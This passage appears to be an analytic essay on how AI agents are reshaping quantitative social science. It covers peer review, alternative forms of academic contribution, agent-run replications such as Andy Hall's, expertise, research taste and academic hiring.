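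Confidentiality is a more practical obstacle, because a reviewer who uploads an unpublished manuscript to a public chatbot may be giving it to a company without the author's consent. STOC deals with this by making every submission public, and it lets reviewers use LLMs if the authors consent. Journals that keep submissions private would need tools that guarantee confidentiality.

Jessica Hullman, in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), wants anyone who proposes an AI check to state what has to be true for it to be useful, so that researchers can debate which risks to accept. She points out that a check becomes a policy once journals build it into reviewing. If a journal scores papers on whether their code runs, for example, authors will make sure it runs, and the score will become a weaker sign of whether the analysis is good. The same problem applies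 to the reproducibility checks that Munger favours as much as to full AI reviews.

Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, shows that timing also matters. If reviewers know in advance what an AI report will cover, they may investigate different things, even if they see the report only after finishing their own reviews. He suggests that journals randomly vary who receives the report and compare how much reviewers disagree, which doesn't require knowing how good the papers are. *Peer Review 2027* calls for this kind of experiment, and any large journal could run it. But editors would need to be careful about treating agreement as success, because reviewers who read the same AI report may all pick up the same mistake.

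## What should count as a contribution besides the journal article

Even if journals change how they assess articles, researchers may still have no reason to produce anything else. Munger addresses this problem in *AI Allows More Diversity in the Forms of Social Science* (2026), a chapter in *Notes on the Future of Quantitative Social Science* (2026), which Rohan Alexander edited after a conference in May. He criticizes "the PDF", his shorthand for the static, peer-reviewed article as the only unit of academic credit.

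An article bundles together a literature review, a theoretical argument, methods, results, conclusions and references. Munger thinks the bundle made sense when the article became standard, because authors could expect each article to have many readers. But universities have had the internet for about thirty years, and he calls it an embarrassment that social scientists did little more with it than put paper journals online. They could have published videos of their experimental procedures, for example, which Munger thinks convey the details far better than text. When he started his newsletter in 2020, he expected the system to collapse under its own absurdity, and five years later he admitted he had been wrong.

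Munger wants to keep the journal article but have other forms of contribution count too. He enjoys writing articles and regards carefully constructed ones as an art form, but he thinks the form has lost value because researchers must write an article for every contribution, however small. If they could get credit for a new measurement or an extra experiment in some other form, they could write fewer articles and take more care over them.

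### A database of what studies assume

An article has to tell a story, and Munger thinks the story hides weak links between its parts. A particular randomised trial becomes evidence about the effect of education on support for the far right, and a player in a mathematical model becomes a voter because the author labels it one. He argues that methodologists know how to judge the trial or the model but pay little attention to whether it fits the claim.

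Munger's alternative is a meta-ontology, an explicit scheme that records theories, treatments, measures, methods and results separately, along with how studies have combined them. AI would extract the entries from published papers. Researchers could then look for untried combinations, or find every result that depends on an outdated method.

He takes his example from Jonathan Mellon, who in *Rain, rain, go away* (2025) reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to the weather. Suppose a researcher wants to know how turnout affects the governing party's vote. Rain looks useful because it keeps some people at home and falls regardless of their politics. The researcher measures how much rain changes the vote, divides by how much it changes turnout, and treats the answer as the effect of turnout. This works only if rain affects the vote through turnout and in no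 other way, an assumption called the exclusion restriction. If a second researcher uses rain to study how people's mood affects the vote, the two assumptions contradict each other. In the simplest linear case:

estimate = true effect + (rain's effect on the vote by other routes ÷ rain's effect on turnout)

Suppose a rainy day lowers turnout by 2 percentage points, and each point of turnout adds 0.1 points to the governing party's vote. If rain also sours people's mood and this lowers the party's vote by another 0.5 points, its vote falls by 0.7 points in total. Dividing that by the 2-point drop in turnout gives an estimate of 0.35 points per point of turnout, more than three times the true effect.

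Each of Mellon's 194 variables is another route by which rainfall might affect the outcome being studied, and he calculated that many of them are strong enough to overturn existing results. Readers of a single rainfall paper would probably not discover this, because authors usually defend the assumption that no such route exists by arguing that it is plausible in their own case. Munger points out that reviews like Mellon's have taken painstaking human work, and he thinks AI could carry them out for all published quantitative social science.

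Researchers would agree much less, though, about whether two surveys both measure polarisation than about what counts as rain. An AI that files a trial under "education" because the trial's author did repeats the step that Munger distrusts. He doesn't say who would settle such disputes, although he expects the choice of a successor to the PDF to be "intensely political and messy".

One way around this would be to make the exact question wording, treatment and sample the permanent record, and let rival groups attach their own labels. Ryan Briggs proposes a similar arrangement for research in general in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*, a chapter in the same volume. He imagines an open store of papers, data and code, a protocol for linking them, and portals that different communities design for their own purposes, much as the web has sites, HTTP and search engines. People would still have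 to agree on the protocol, but no single institution would have to decide what counts as education.

Missing information is harder to deal with. In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) argue that when a theory doesn't specify a condition, such as group size or the time allowed, researchers often choose it arbitrarily and don't document the choice. After a century of experiments on whether groups outperform the same number of people working alone, the results still conflict. Almaatouq and colleagues don't think any later review can work out how the relevant factors combine, because nobody designed the experiments to be comparable. If they are right, researchers could use a database of old papers to expose conflicting assumptions, as Mellon did, but not to combine the papers into a single body of evidence.

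### Results that change after publication

An article doesn't change after publication, which is a particular problem if findings expire, so Munger would like researchers to keep some results up to date. His example is affective polarisation, the dislike between supporters of rival parties. The American National Election Studies ask people the same questions at every presidential election, but a researcher who wants to publish the latest figure must also offer some theoretical novelty. Munger would put the measure on a public dashboard that anyone could cite. For a more complicated study, the contribution would be a data pipeline and code, which AI could rerun on new data, perhaps with better methods.

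Some websites already do part of this. In *All Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Trending*, Mike Burnham mentions Voteview and the Polarization Research Lab, which host web apps and interactive data. He also observes that even simple code can take social scientists a lot of time, since few have trained as software developers. Coding agents should help, but somebody still has to pay for the site after the grant runs out and notice when a data provider changes its files.

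Briggs expects cheap retesting to suit claims that rest on regular surveys, because new data are collected anyway. Other claims, including many of those that go out of date fastest, need new experiments or fieldwork, which will stay expensive. A survey that runs every four years can't track a platform that changes every few months, and rerunning the code from Munger's Twitter experiment would not restore Twitter to what it was when he ran it.

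A changing result also makes citations ambiguous. If an author cites a polarisation score of 40 and the dashboard later shows 45, readers need to know whether opinion changed, the survey changed or someone corrected a mistake. Munger acknowledges that libraries can archive PDFs and that new forms would need something equivalent, but he leaves the details open. Software developers already handle this by saving each version with a date and a list of changes. Authors could then cite the version they used. It would also help if maintainers never changed the data and the method in the same update. Munger says he doesn't see why researchers should care very much about being able to repeat earlier work, but they should in this case, because without the old version nobody could tell whether the score moved because opinion changed or because the code did.

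In *The Shifting Production Function*, Brodeur and Barbarioli describe AI as both potential infrastructure for continuous verification and a source of new threats to validity. Jessica Hullman describes encountering both in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), after she had Claude Code re-analyse one of her own papers. The study compared how well people labelled images when shown a model's uncertainty in different ways. She asked Claude Code to reproduce the results and then vary the main analytic decisions, and deliberately gave it little advice. This was much faster than doing the work herself. But at first it looked only at the overall effect, although her hypotheses were about specific conditions, and it ended by reporting how often the results were significant across all versions of the analysis.

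That percentage means very little, because the versions are not a random sample of anything. Suppose five out of ten analyses give a significant result. Adding ten slight variations on one of those five, all also significant, raises the share from 50% to 75% without adding any evidence. Hullman expects many automated meta-analyses to have a similar fault, giving very precise averages of studies that have little in common. She noticed the agent's mistakes because she knew the study and the theory. Better instructions or a newer agent might prevent those mistakes, but nobody checks a self-updating dashboard the way she did. Automatic updates seem reasonable for a stable descriptive measure, but a named person should approve any change of method.

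### Discounting old papers

Munger goes further in a footnote, where he suggests treating a paper's results as no longer valid if its methods are no longer valid, since nobody would publish the paper today. He admits this could get "very nasty, interpersonally", but thinks researchers already do it implicitly. He also thinks students would benefit from having less old literature to master.

A flaw in a paper's method removes a reason to believe its result, but the result may still be true. Mellon's approach to rainfall is better than rejecting results outright, because he estimated whether the violations were large enough to matter. Readers who know that can judge how much to discount each paper. Munger's database would also help, since it could mark an estimate as unreliable while keeping the paper's data and measures in use. If the data are still available, rerunning the analysis with a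 current method would be fairer than dismissing the paper.

### Many experiments on one problem

Authors competing for space in elite journals now pack several experiments into one article. Munger welcomes the extra data, but says authors still have to present it as a single story, which encourages them to play down differences between the experiments. Where the theory is well developed, he would prefer many labs to test variations on the same experiment and pool the results.

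Munger cites *The role of topic choice in cross-partisan conversations*, in which James Houghton and Duncan Watts paired Republicans with Democrats for video conversations and varied the topics, including how political they were and how much the participants disagreed. He says work like this doesn't need theoretical innovation and only needs to move quickly through the possible combinations.

The results suggest otherwise. In the 2025 version, which Munger cites, outcomes varied far more within topics than between them. In the 2026 version, the topic explained just 2% of the variation, and no measure of how political a topic was predicted which conversations went well. Conversations tended to go better when people felt their partner listened, so Houghton and Watts now recommend studying the interaction itself. That requires new theory about what to vary. It also requires a new experiment,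 because people may say they felt heard when a conversation went well for some other reason. Still, the method deserves some credit for showing how little the choice of topic matters.

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, had more success with a problem that researchers had studied for over two decades. In a public goods game, players decide how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. With four players and a multiplier of two, anyone who contributes a coin gets half a coin back. Each player therefore does best by contributing nothing, although they would all be better off if everyone contributed. Researchers disagree about whether it helps to let players pay to punish each other.

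The team varied 14 features of the game, including its length, the size of the group and whether players could chat. They ran 320 conditions once each to look for patterns, then tested their predictions on 40 new conditions, which they ran 8 to 12 times each. In all, 7,100 people took part. Punishment made players contribute more on average, but in the new conditions its effect on a measure of group earnings ranged from a 44% fall to a 29% rise.

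A statistical model built on the first set of conditions explained 53% of the variation in how well groups with punishment did in the second set. The average forecast of 53 academics explained 2%, and that of 500 laypeople explained 5%. No individual forecaster beat the model. The model's lead over the academics' average was not quite statistically significant, because there were only 20 new settings to predict. The model also found patterns that would be hard to find by testing one feature at a time. For example, longer games made punishment more effective only when players could communicate. The cost and severity of punishment, which researchers have studied most, hardly affected the predictions.

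One team collected all these data with one interface, so they don't show that separate laboratories could pool their results as successfully. The laboratories would have to agree on a procedure and on which features to vary, and they could easily leave out something important. Munger's example of smartphones and protest shows that some features don't exist yet when researchers list what to vary. Alsobay and colleagues call their list a first step. In *Experiment commensurability does not necessitate research consolidation*, Milena Tsvetkova supports making experiments more comparable but wants independent work and adversarial debate to continue. Munger seems to agree, since he hopes social science will never resemble CERN, the giant European physics laboratory.

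### Cheap results still need judges and readers

Briggs thinks that as AI makes research easier to produce, the bottlenecks will be attention and adjudication, which means deciding which claims to believe. He expects AI to do most of the checking of whether a claim is coherent and the analysis is sound. But finding out whether a result would recur in new data still requires collecting the data. The present system already does this badly, and he notes that published statistically significant estimates are about three times as large as those found in replications.

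He expects AI to make things worse at first. When research took a lot of effort, a paper was at least some evidence that its author had thought the question worth checking. Now an author can easily run many analyses and build a coherent theory around whichever looks best.

Munger's new forms could ease the problem if they replaced articles. One model of 360 conditions is easier to take in than 360 papers, and it is more trustworthy if, as in the punishment study, the team uses every condition whether or not the result is significant. A dashboard could replace a series of minor papers on polarisation. But if researchers produce the new forms on top of the usual number of articles, there will be even more to check and read. Munger hopes the new forms will replace run-of-the-mill articles, but that depends largely on what gets people hired.

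### Credit

Munger can't list his newsletter posts on his CV or in the report that his department sends to external reviewers every five years, because the posts haven't been peer reviewed. Committees have some reason to favour journal articles. They often have to judge work outside their own specialities, and they know that an editor and other researchers have examined a published article. They have no such assurance about a dashboard. A university that counted dashboards would have to assess them itself, and its junior researchers might struggle to get jobs at universities that didn't count them. Journal articles can therefore remain the only work that counts even if many committee members dislike this.

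Munger remarks that "no pdf can overthrow the reign of pdfs". Someone who attacks the system in an article earns credit within it and leaves everyone else's incentives unchanged. Munger borrows the anarchist idea of prefiguration, that people should start creating the society they want within their own organisations, to work out the problems and show that it can be done. He concludes that for science this means reforming institutions.

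Munger describes the journal he co-founded as his largest contribution of this kind. It publishes descriptive work as articles so that researchers get credit for it, which changes what an article can contain more than it changes the form. The same compromise might help other kinds of work. A journal could review a dashboard, publish a short article about it that committees would recognise, and check the dashboard again every few years. A public log of contributions might better suit someone who had run 20 conditions of a shared experiment, as long as committees didn't simply count the entries.

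Munger concedes that building institutions is extremely difficult for people without tenure. He expects established academics to adopt new forms of contribution because the data will be useful to them. Junior researchers already face too much competition for too few permanent jobs, and Munger worries that making contributions easier could worsen their position. If everyone can produce more, each candidate may need more to stand out.

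### An essay dictated to Claude

Committees also want to know who did the work. Munger dictated the first draft of his essay to Claude Opus 4.7 while walking his infant son. In his AI usage statement, he says he told Claude to clean up the transcript, organise some of the threads, keep his exact words as far as possible and mark any significant additions. He then edited the draft, added citations, and rewrote or deleted the marked passages. He considers all the text his own insofar as Claude followed these instructions. He says he can't verify that it did, and he doesn't think this is especially important.

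He compares the process to dictating to a typist or secretary, as academics once did. The comparison is fair when it comes to responsibility, because he supplied the argument, revised the text and put his name to it. It is less convincing for the structure, which Claude helped create. Comparing the essay with the original transcript would show which words were his, but not how much Claude's arrangement of the ideas influenced his revisions. That matters little in an essay by an established academic, but more when a hiring committee uses two candidates' papers to judge how well each can think.

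## What academics should do when AI can do much of the research

### A published paper extended in an hour

Around the start of 2026, Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, had Claude Code reproduce a paper he had published in 2020 and extend it to newer elections. He and his co-authors had studied whether mailing a ballot to every registered voter helps one party. They compared counties in California, Utah and Washington, which adopted the policy at different times. Turnout rose by about two percentage points, and the Democrats' share of the vote hardly changed.

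Hall described the procedure to Matt Grossmann in the podcast interview *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?* (2026). He gave the ordinary Claude chatbot the old paper and its files, and the chatbot wrote long instructions for Claude Code. Claude Code then worked in stages and tested each one, while Hall did little more than tell it to continue.

Munger says Claude more or less designed and carried out a published paper in a weekend. But in Hall's own account, *The 100x Research Institution* (2026), the run took less than an hour and cost about $10, and most of the design came from the original paper. Hall then asked Graham Straus, a PhD student at UCLA, to update the paper without AI and to check Claude's code line by line. Claude's data correlated with Straus's at above 0.999, and it dated the policy correctly in 29 of 30 California counties. Straus at first made the same mistake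 about the thirtieth because of a confusing website. Claude also left out some elections for governor and senator. These errors barely affected the estimates. Claude's worst work was a set of analyses that went beyond the original paper. Hall says he would have told a graduate student to redo them.

Hall proposes an institute in which a few senior scholars each direct dozens of agents, and eventually hundreds. His term "100x" refers to 100 times the effort behind a piece of research, not necessarily 100 times as many papers. One of his examples is a database of the electoral rules of every democracy. He also proposes having an agent reproduce each new paper from the raw data before anyone posts it. He concedes that no amount of computing can create new natural experiments like the one his paper relied on.

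### Bricks without builders

Munger replied in *Saving Academics from Themselves* (2026), an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. Universities reward academics for papers, so each academic would like to write 100 times as many. Munger thinks the whole project becomes absurd if everyone does, because research produces expertise as well as papers. Someone who spends years designing an experiment, collecting data and changing their mind learns a great deal, and the article passes on only some of it. If an AI agent does the work, the article still appears, but nobody learns what a person would have learned by doing it.

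Munger borrows an image from a letter that Bernard Forscher published in *Science* in 1963. Forscher describes scientists as builders who make edifices (explanations) out of bricks (facts). The brickmakers become obsessed with bricks, and when people remind them about the edifices, they answer that with enough bricks, the builders can pick out what they need.

This is only partly fair as a reply to Hall. He warns about floods of bad papers, easily checked questions crowding out important ones, and p-hacking (trying many analyses and reporting the statistically significant ones). But he had also suggested that one academic could use Claude Code to write thousands of empirical papers a year, as the political scientist Henry Farrell recounts in *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* (2026).

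Other people are already using AI to produce papers in bulk. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* describes 651 papers that AI agents at the Social Catalyst Lab wrote without human guidance, each estimating a causal effect from real data. Straus took several days to verify one paper. At three days each, checking all 651 as thoroughly would take one person more than eight years.

### Which part of the work makes an expert

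Munger wants AI to take over the grunt work, as laptops took over from punchcards, and to make every step of research more efficient. He also wants academics to keep the experience that makes them experts. He doesn't say how to tell which work gives them that experience, and Hall's case suggests this is difficult for data collection, the sort of work people are most eager to hand over. After 2020, a new California law changed what it meant for a county to have the policy, so Hall's original definition no longer quite fit. Claude Code applied the definition anyway and didn't mention the problem. Hall thinks most research assistants would have done the same, but that an exceptional one would have noticed the problem while collecting the data.

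Dave Karpf, in *Can AI Replace Social Science Researchers?* (2026), gives an example of how to keep some of that experience. In 2007 he created a ranking of American political blogs and coded the first results by hand. His father, who used to build databases for a living, then automated it, and every month the two of them talked through the odd results. Karpf says he would have an agent write the code today, but would stay close enough to the data to recognise the errors. Researchers could make it a rule to do a new kind of analysis by hand the first time and automate the repeats.

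In *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, Rainey (2026) argues that the benefits of agents are now beyond dispute. He suggests that the main product of a project may be the process that leads from the dataset to the paper, which in political science is typically 500 to 2,500 lines of code. He wants researchers to make reasonable decisions, actually carry them out, and make both easy to check. Agents can do much of the work of carrying out and documenting decisions, but a researcher who also lets them make the decisions will probably learn little from the project.

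Munger's view of expertise also provides the best argument for the ban on AI that he fears. He predicts that many social science professors will want one unless academics reform their research practice within a few years. They would make each other sign statements that they had not used AI and search papers for suspicious punctuation. He compares them to a dockworkers' union that keeps out better machinery to preserve its members' way of life. He expects academics to resist whatever administrators or technology companies impose, because they gave up higher pay for jobs in which nobody can tell them what to do. But a professor who keeps agents out of a first-year methods course may simply want students to learn the methods. That is a much better reason to limit AI in training than to ban it for researchers who already know the methods.

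### What to do with the time saved

Many academics have privately told Munger that they barely read because they're too busy writing papers. He quotes a 2019 speech by Duncan Watts, who had spent 20 years writing papers for someone else to apply before realising that nobody was doing so. If AI makes papers quicker to write, academics could use the time saved to read and work out what existing studies show together. Munger considers such synthesis one of the hardest open problems in social science methods. However, tenure committees don't count reading, so academics still have good reason to spend that time writing more papers.

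Munger also wants universities to protect long-running datasets, such as Varieties of Democracy, the Penn World Tables on economic growth and the American National Election Studies. For decades, academics have measured the same things in the same way for these datasets. Few companies have any reason to do that, and governments may politicise the data or stop paying for it. AI probably helps this proposal more than his others. Karpf, who abandoned a blog ranking he ran with his father in 2010 because it had become more trouble than it was worth, thinks agents could maintain datasets that would otherwise be neglected.

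Munger next suggests that academics help amateurs. One author who tried to estimate how many people use GLP-1 drugs, which include popular weight-loss injections, made several beginners' mistakes in survey methods. He noticed because the answer was preposterous, but a subtler mistake could have given him a wrong answer that looked right. Aella, a blogger known for her surveys about sex, has said that an influential analysis of hers used correlations that didn't suit the data, because she was still learning statistics. Munger wants academics to take the role that Don Campbell, a founder of policy studies, called the "methodological servant", and to set up public forms of peer review for questions that matter to ordinary people.

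But journals already lack reviewers, and amateurs with coding agents could produce far more analyses than academics can check one at a time. Methodologists could help more people by writing instructions for the agents. Hall keeps a file of rules that Claude Code reads at the start of every project, and he adds a rule whenever he catches a new kind of mistake. Survey methodologists could publish a file like that for anyone to use. It wouldn't prevent every error, but it would leave fewer for reviewers to catch.

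### Talking

Munger thinks academics should talk to the public more, including in short videos, partly because AI is "still much worse at talking" than at writing. He calls this a short-run advantage, and it has already shrunk. Since 2024, Google's NotebookLM has turned documents into podcast-style conversations between two synthetic hosts, and people can talk aloud with the main chatbots. AI may still write better than it talks, but someone who only wants a clear spoken explanation no longer needs an academic.

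His other reasons would hold even if AI talked well. People may prefer to listen to someone they know and can argue with. They also value knowing that others are following the same conversation. Many YouTube creators end up saying whatever their audience wants to hear, and Munger thinks academics can resist this because their income doesn't depend on their audience. That protection would weaken if universities started rewarding popularity, and Munger himself complains that a bad study that goes viral still counts towards tenure. Karpf points to political risks too, since researchers who study online misinformation have faced years of harassment, including from members of Congress.

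Munger also wants academics to take talking to each other more seriously. He finds conversation faster than writing for open-ended questions, such as how to reform social science, and proposes filming and archiving debates about the state of the field. He says academics apply enormous rigour to articles and almost none to how they talk, except in the job talk, the presentation candidates give when applying for a post. In a debate, speakers also have to answer questions they didn't prepare for, which makes it harder to present work they don't understand.

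### Taste

In his post on peer review, Munger calls taste "our most valuable asset", but he doesn't define it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They tested how well AI models design experiments and interpret results on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting data to train a language model on. Each model chose the experiments and a separate coding agent ran them, so coding skill didn't affect the comparison. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt.

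Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what an expert achieved in 40. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled about every 15 months.

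This weakens the assumption that designing experiments will remain a human strength. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and made the tasks easy to score, with quick feedback. Someone who studies a presidential election can't rerun it with a different campaign, and no script can score the conclusion. Online experiments are closer to the TasteVal tasks because researchers can repeat them cheaply. Academics haven't shown very good taste there either, since they forecast the results of the punishment experiments described earlier badly.

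Social scientists who use agents give Munger more support. Hall told Grossmann in February 2026 that AI lacked good taste in design details, such as how to word a survey question or code an outcome, and was poor at coming up with paper ideas. He expected it to keep improving, and TasteVal tested newer models than the one he had used, so his assessment may already be out of date.

Grossmann has noticed a similar weakness when AI does peer review. After writing his own reviews of papers, he asks three chatbots to review them too. He finds their reviews roughly as good as the ones authors usually get from journals, and more consistent, but he still prefers his own because they identify the most important point. He also mentions the economist Joshua Gans, who spent a year on AI-led projects and got some published but was disappointed, especially by how hard it was to judge which ideas were good.

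Taste may still be a human advantage in social science, but basing a profession's future on it is risky. Munger has a better argument, which starts from a paradox he keeps returning to in Lampedusa's novel *The Leopard*: if we want things to stay as they are, things will have to change. In the January 2026 post, he wants to preserve human control of social science. Even if AI became better than academics at designing studies, people could reasonably want to decide which questions about their own societies deserve an answer.

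### How much of the old work is worth defending

Alexander Kustov (2026), in *Academics Need to Wake Up on AI*, thinks AI already does most social science research tasks, including literature reviews, data analysis and conceptual synthesis, better than the average professor worldwide. He accuses critics of a double standard, since the present system routinely produces work that fails to replicate. *You should be freaking out about AI* reports that redoing an AI-generated paper's analyses by hand turned up no errors. It judges the result of a longer back-and-forth with OpenAI's Codex good enough for an average journal in the top quarter.

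That supports Kustov on execution, although it is one person's verdict. His comparison with the average professor doesn't settle much about the best research, which may matter more for what a field learns. But it is a problem for Munger's plans, because if an agent analyses data better than the average professor, most professors will be of limited use to amateurs who already have the agent. Munger needs methodologists who can still find the agent's mistakes.

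Karpf agrees that the journal article is probably finished as the main unit of academic production, and says "good riddance". He argues that universities used articles to keep score, and that researchers who find Claude Code is a better social scientist than they are must have stopped asking interesting questions and started trying to win. He advises people to decide what they want to know and find it out. This is excellent advice for someone with tenure, but harder to follow for a researcher whose next contract depends on publishing articles. Karpf knows this, having nearly left academia himself before Rutgers University happened to hire a group of people in 2010.

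Farrell worries that LLMs will produce more and more research of the same few kinds. When one kind of article gets through peer review, other researchers copy it, and it becomes a genre. His example is the survey experiment, in which researchers randomly vary what respondents read before answering. Political scientists publish a great many of these because they offer an easy causal story, but he thinks few teach anyone much. LLMs are very good at reproducing genres and, in his view, poor at recognising what is new.

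He cites a study in *Nature* by James Evans and colleagues, who used a language model to classify over 40 million papers. Scientists who used AI published more, were cited more and were promoted sooner, but AI-assisted research covered a narrower range of topics. The study covers the natural sciences and mostly older machine learning, and it doesn't show that AI caused the narrowing. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) uses more recent evidence from preprints and finds that abstracts in AI research have become more alike since November 2022. Papers did not seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems, although such a count gives the proof of a famous conjecture the same weight as any other theorem. These findings don't make sameness inevitable. Farrell compares LLMs to Autotune, which probably made most pop music blander but also let some musicians do strange and interesting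 things.

Funding may shape social science as much as AI does. Farrell (2026) argues in *How should social science think about AI?* that the US government is cutting funding for social science just as OpenAI and Anthropic promise large sums for research on the transition to an AI economy. He suspects that the companies would rather smooth that transition than question it. Hall wants AI companies to fund researchers inside universities, and his later essay, *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?*, appeared in a series that OpenAI paid for, although the publisher kept editorial control. The funding doesn't make Hall wrong, but Munger defends universities largely on the grounds that academics are independent, and even tenured academics need funding for surveys and experiments.

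### Too many graduate students

Munger's suggestions for using the time AI saves assume that academics can choose how to spend it. Suppose 100 candidates compete for 10 permanent posts, and each has time to write four papers. If AI halves the time a paper takes, a candidate who still writes four and spends the rest of the time reading will lose to one who writes eight. So everyone writes eight, and they compete for the same ten posts with no more time to read than before.

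Munger acknowledges that there are too many graduate students for the permanent posts available, and says that without a remedy, any system of rewards will waste people's effort. He finds it "deeply unsatisfying, even immoral" to leave them to compete for those posts. But he can't see a solution coming from within science, because he thinks the causes are material conditions outside it. Karpf's account supports him, as it describes universities replacing permanent posts with cheaper, insecure ones after decades of declining public investment.

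He concedes a little too much, though. Hiring committees could read two papers by each candidate and ignore the rest, which would remove most of the advantage of writing eight. That would not create any posts, but it would give candidates more reason to spend the saved time improving their best work. Departments also decide how many doctoral students to admit.

AI may push departments to admit fewer graduate students. Hall estimates that a very skilled graduate student would need two days to extend his paper and would cost about $1,040, compared with $10 for an agent. His institute would rely on a small team of experts instead of a traditional lab full of students and postdocs. Smaller intakes would ease the competition, but if departments cut too far, they would eventually run short of people who can check the agents. Hall tells his students to complete the normal training before using Claude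 Code, because they have to know how to do an analysis before they can direct one.

The competition may also become less fair. In Anthropic's survey, twice as many researchers with typically male names as with typically female names used coding agents, and researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use them. If output decides who gets hired and coding agents raise output, the first to benefit will often be people who already had advantages.

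### Slow universities, fast findings

Munger admires universities for being slow. He borrows Stewart Brand's idea of pace layers, in which a healthy system has parts that change at different speeds, and he thinks people will depend more on the slow parts as AI speeds up everything else. For example, tenured academics can run randomised trials that take years because they won't lose their jobs over a null result. Yet he has argued since 2023 that social science should speed up, because its findings go out of date. A five-year trial makes sense for a school reform that will still be relevant afterwards, but not for a social media platform that will have changed several times by then.

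Munger could hold both views by asking for quick publication while defending slow training and stable measurement. The American National Election Studies can report a change in public opinion as soon as new data arrive because its questions have stayed the same for decades. Similarly, an expert who took ten years to train may be able to spot the flaw in a new analysis in ten minutes.

Munger describes research as a conversation with the past and wants academics to read more, but he also wants to discount papers with outdated methods and spare students some of the old literature. This advice is hard to reconcile, but one answer is to read old papers for their questions and ideas while being much more sceptical about their estimates.

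Munger cites a working paper by the economists David Cutler and Edward Glaeser on how universities have survived for nearly a thousand years, and he expects them to survive again by reinventing themselves. But he thinks social scientists have only a few years to reform, whereas Oxford had centuries. A student who starts a six-year doctorate now will need a job at the end of it, whether or not the reforms have happened.
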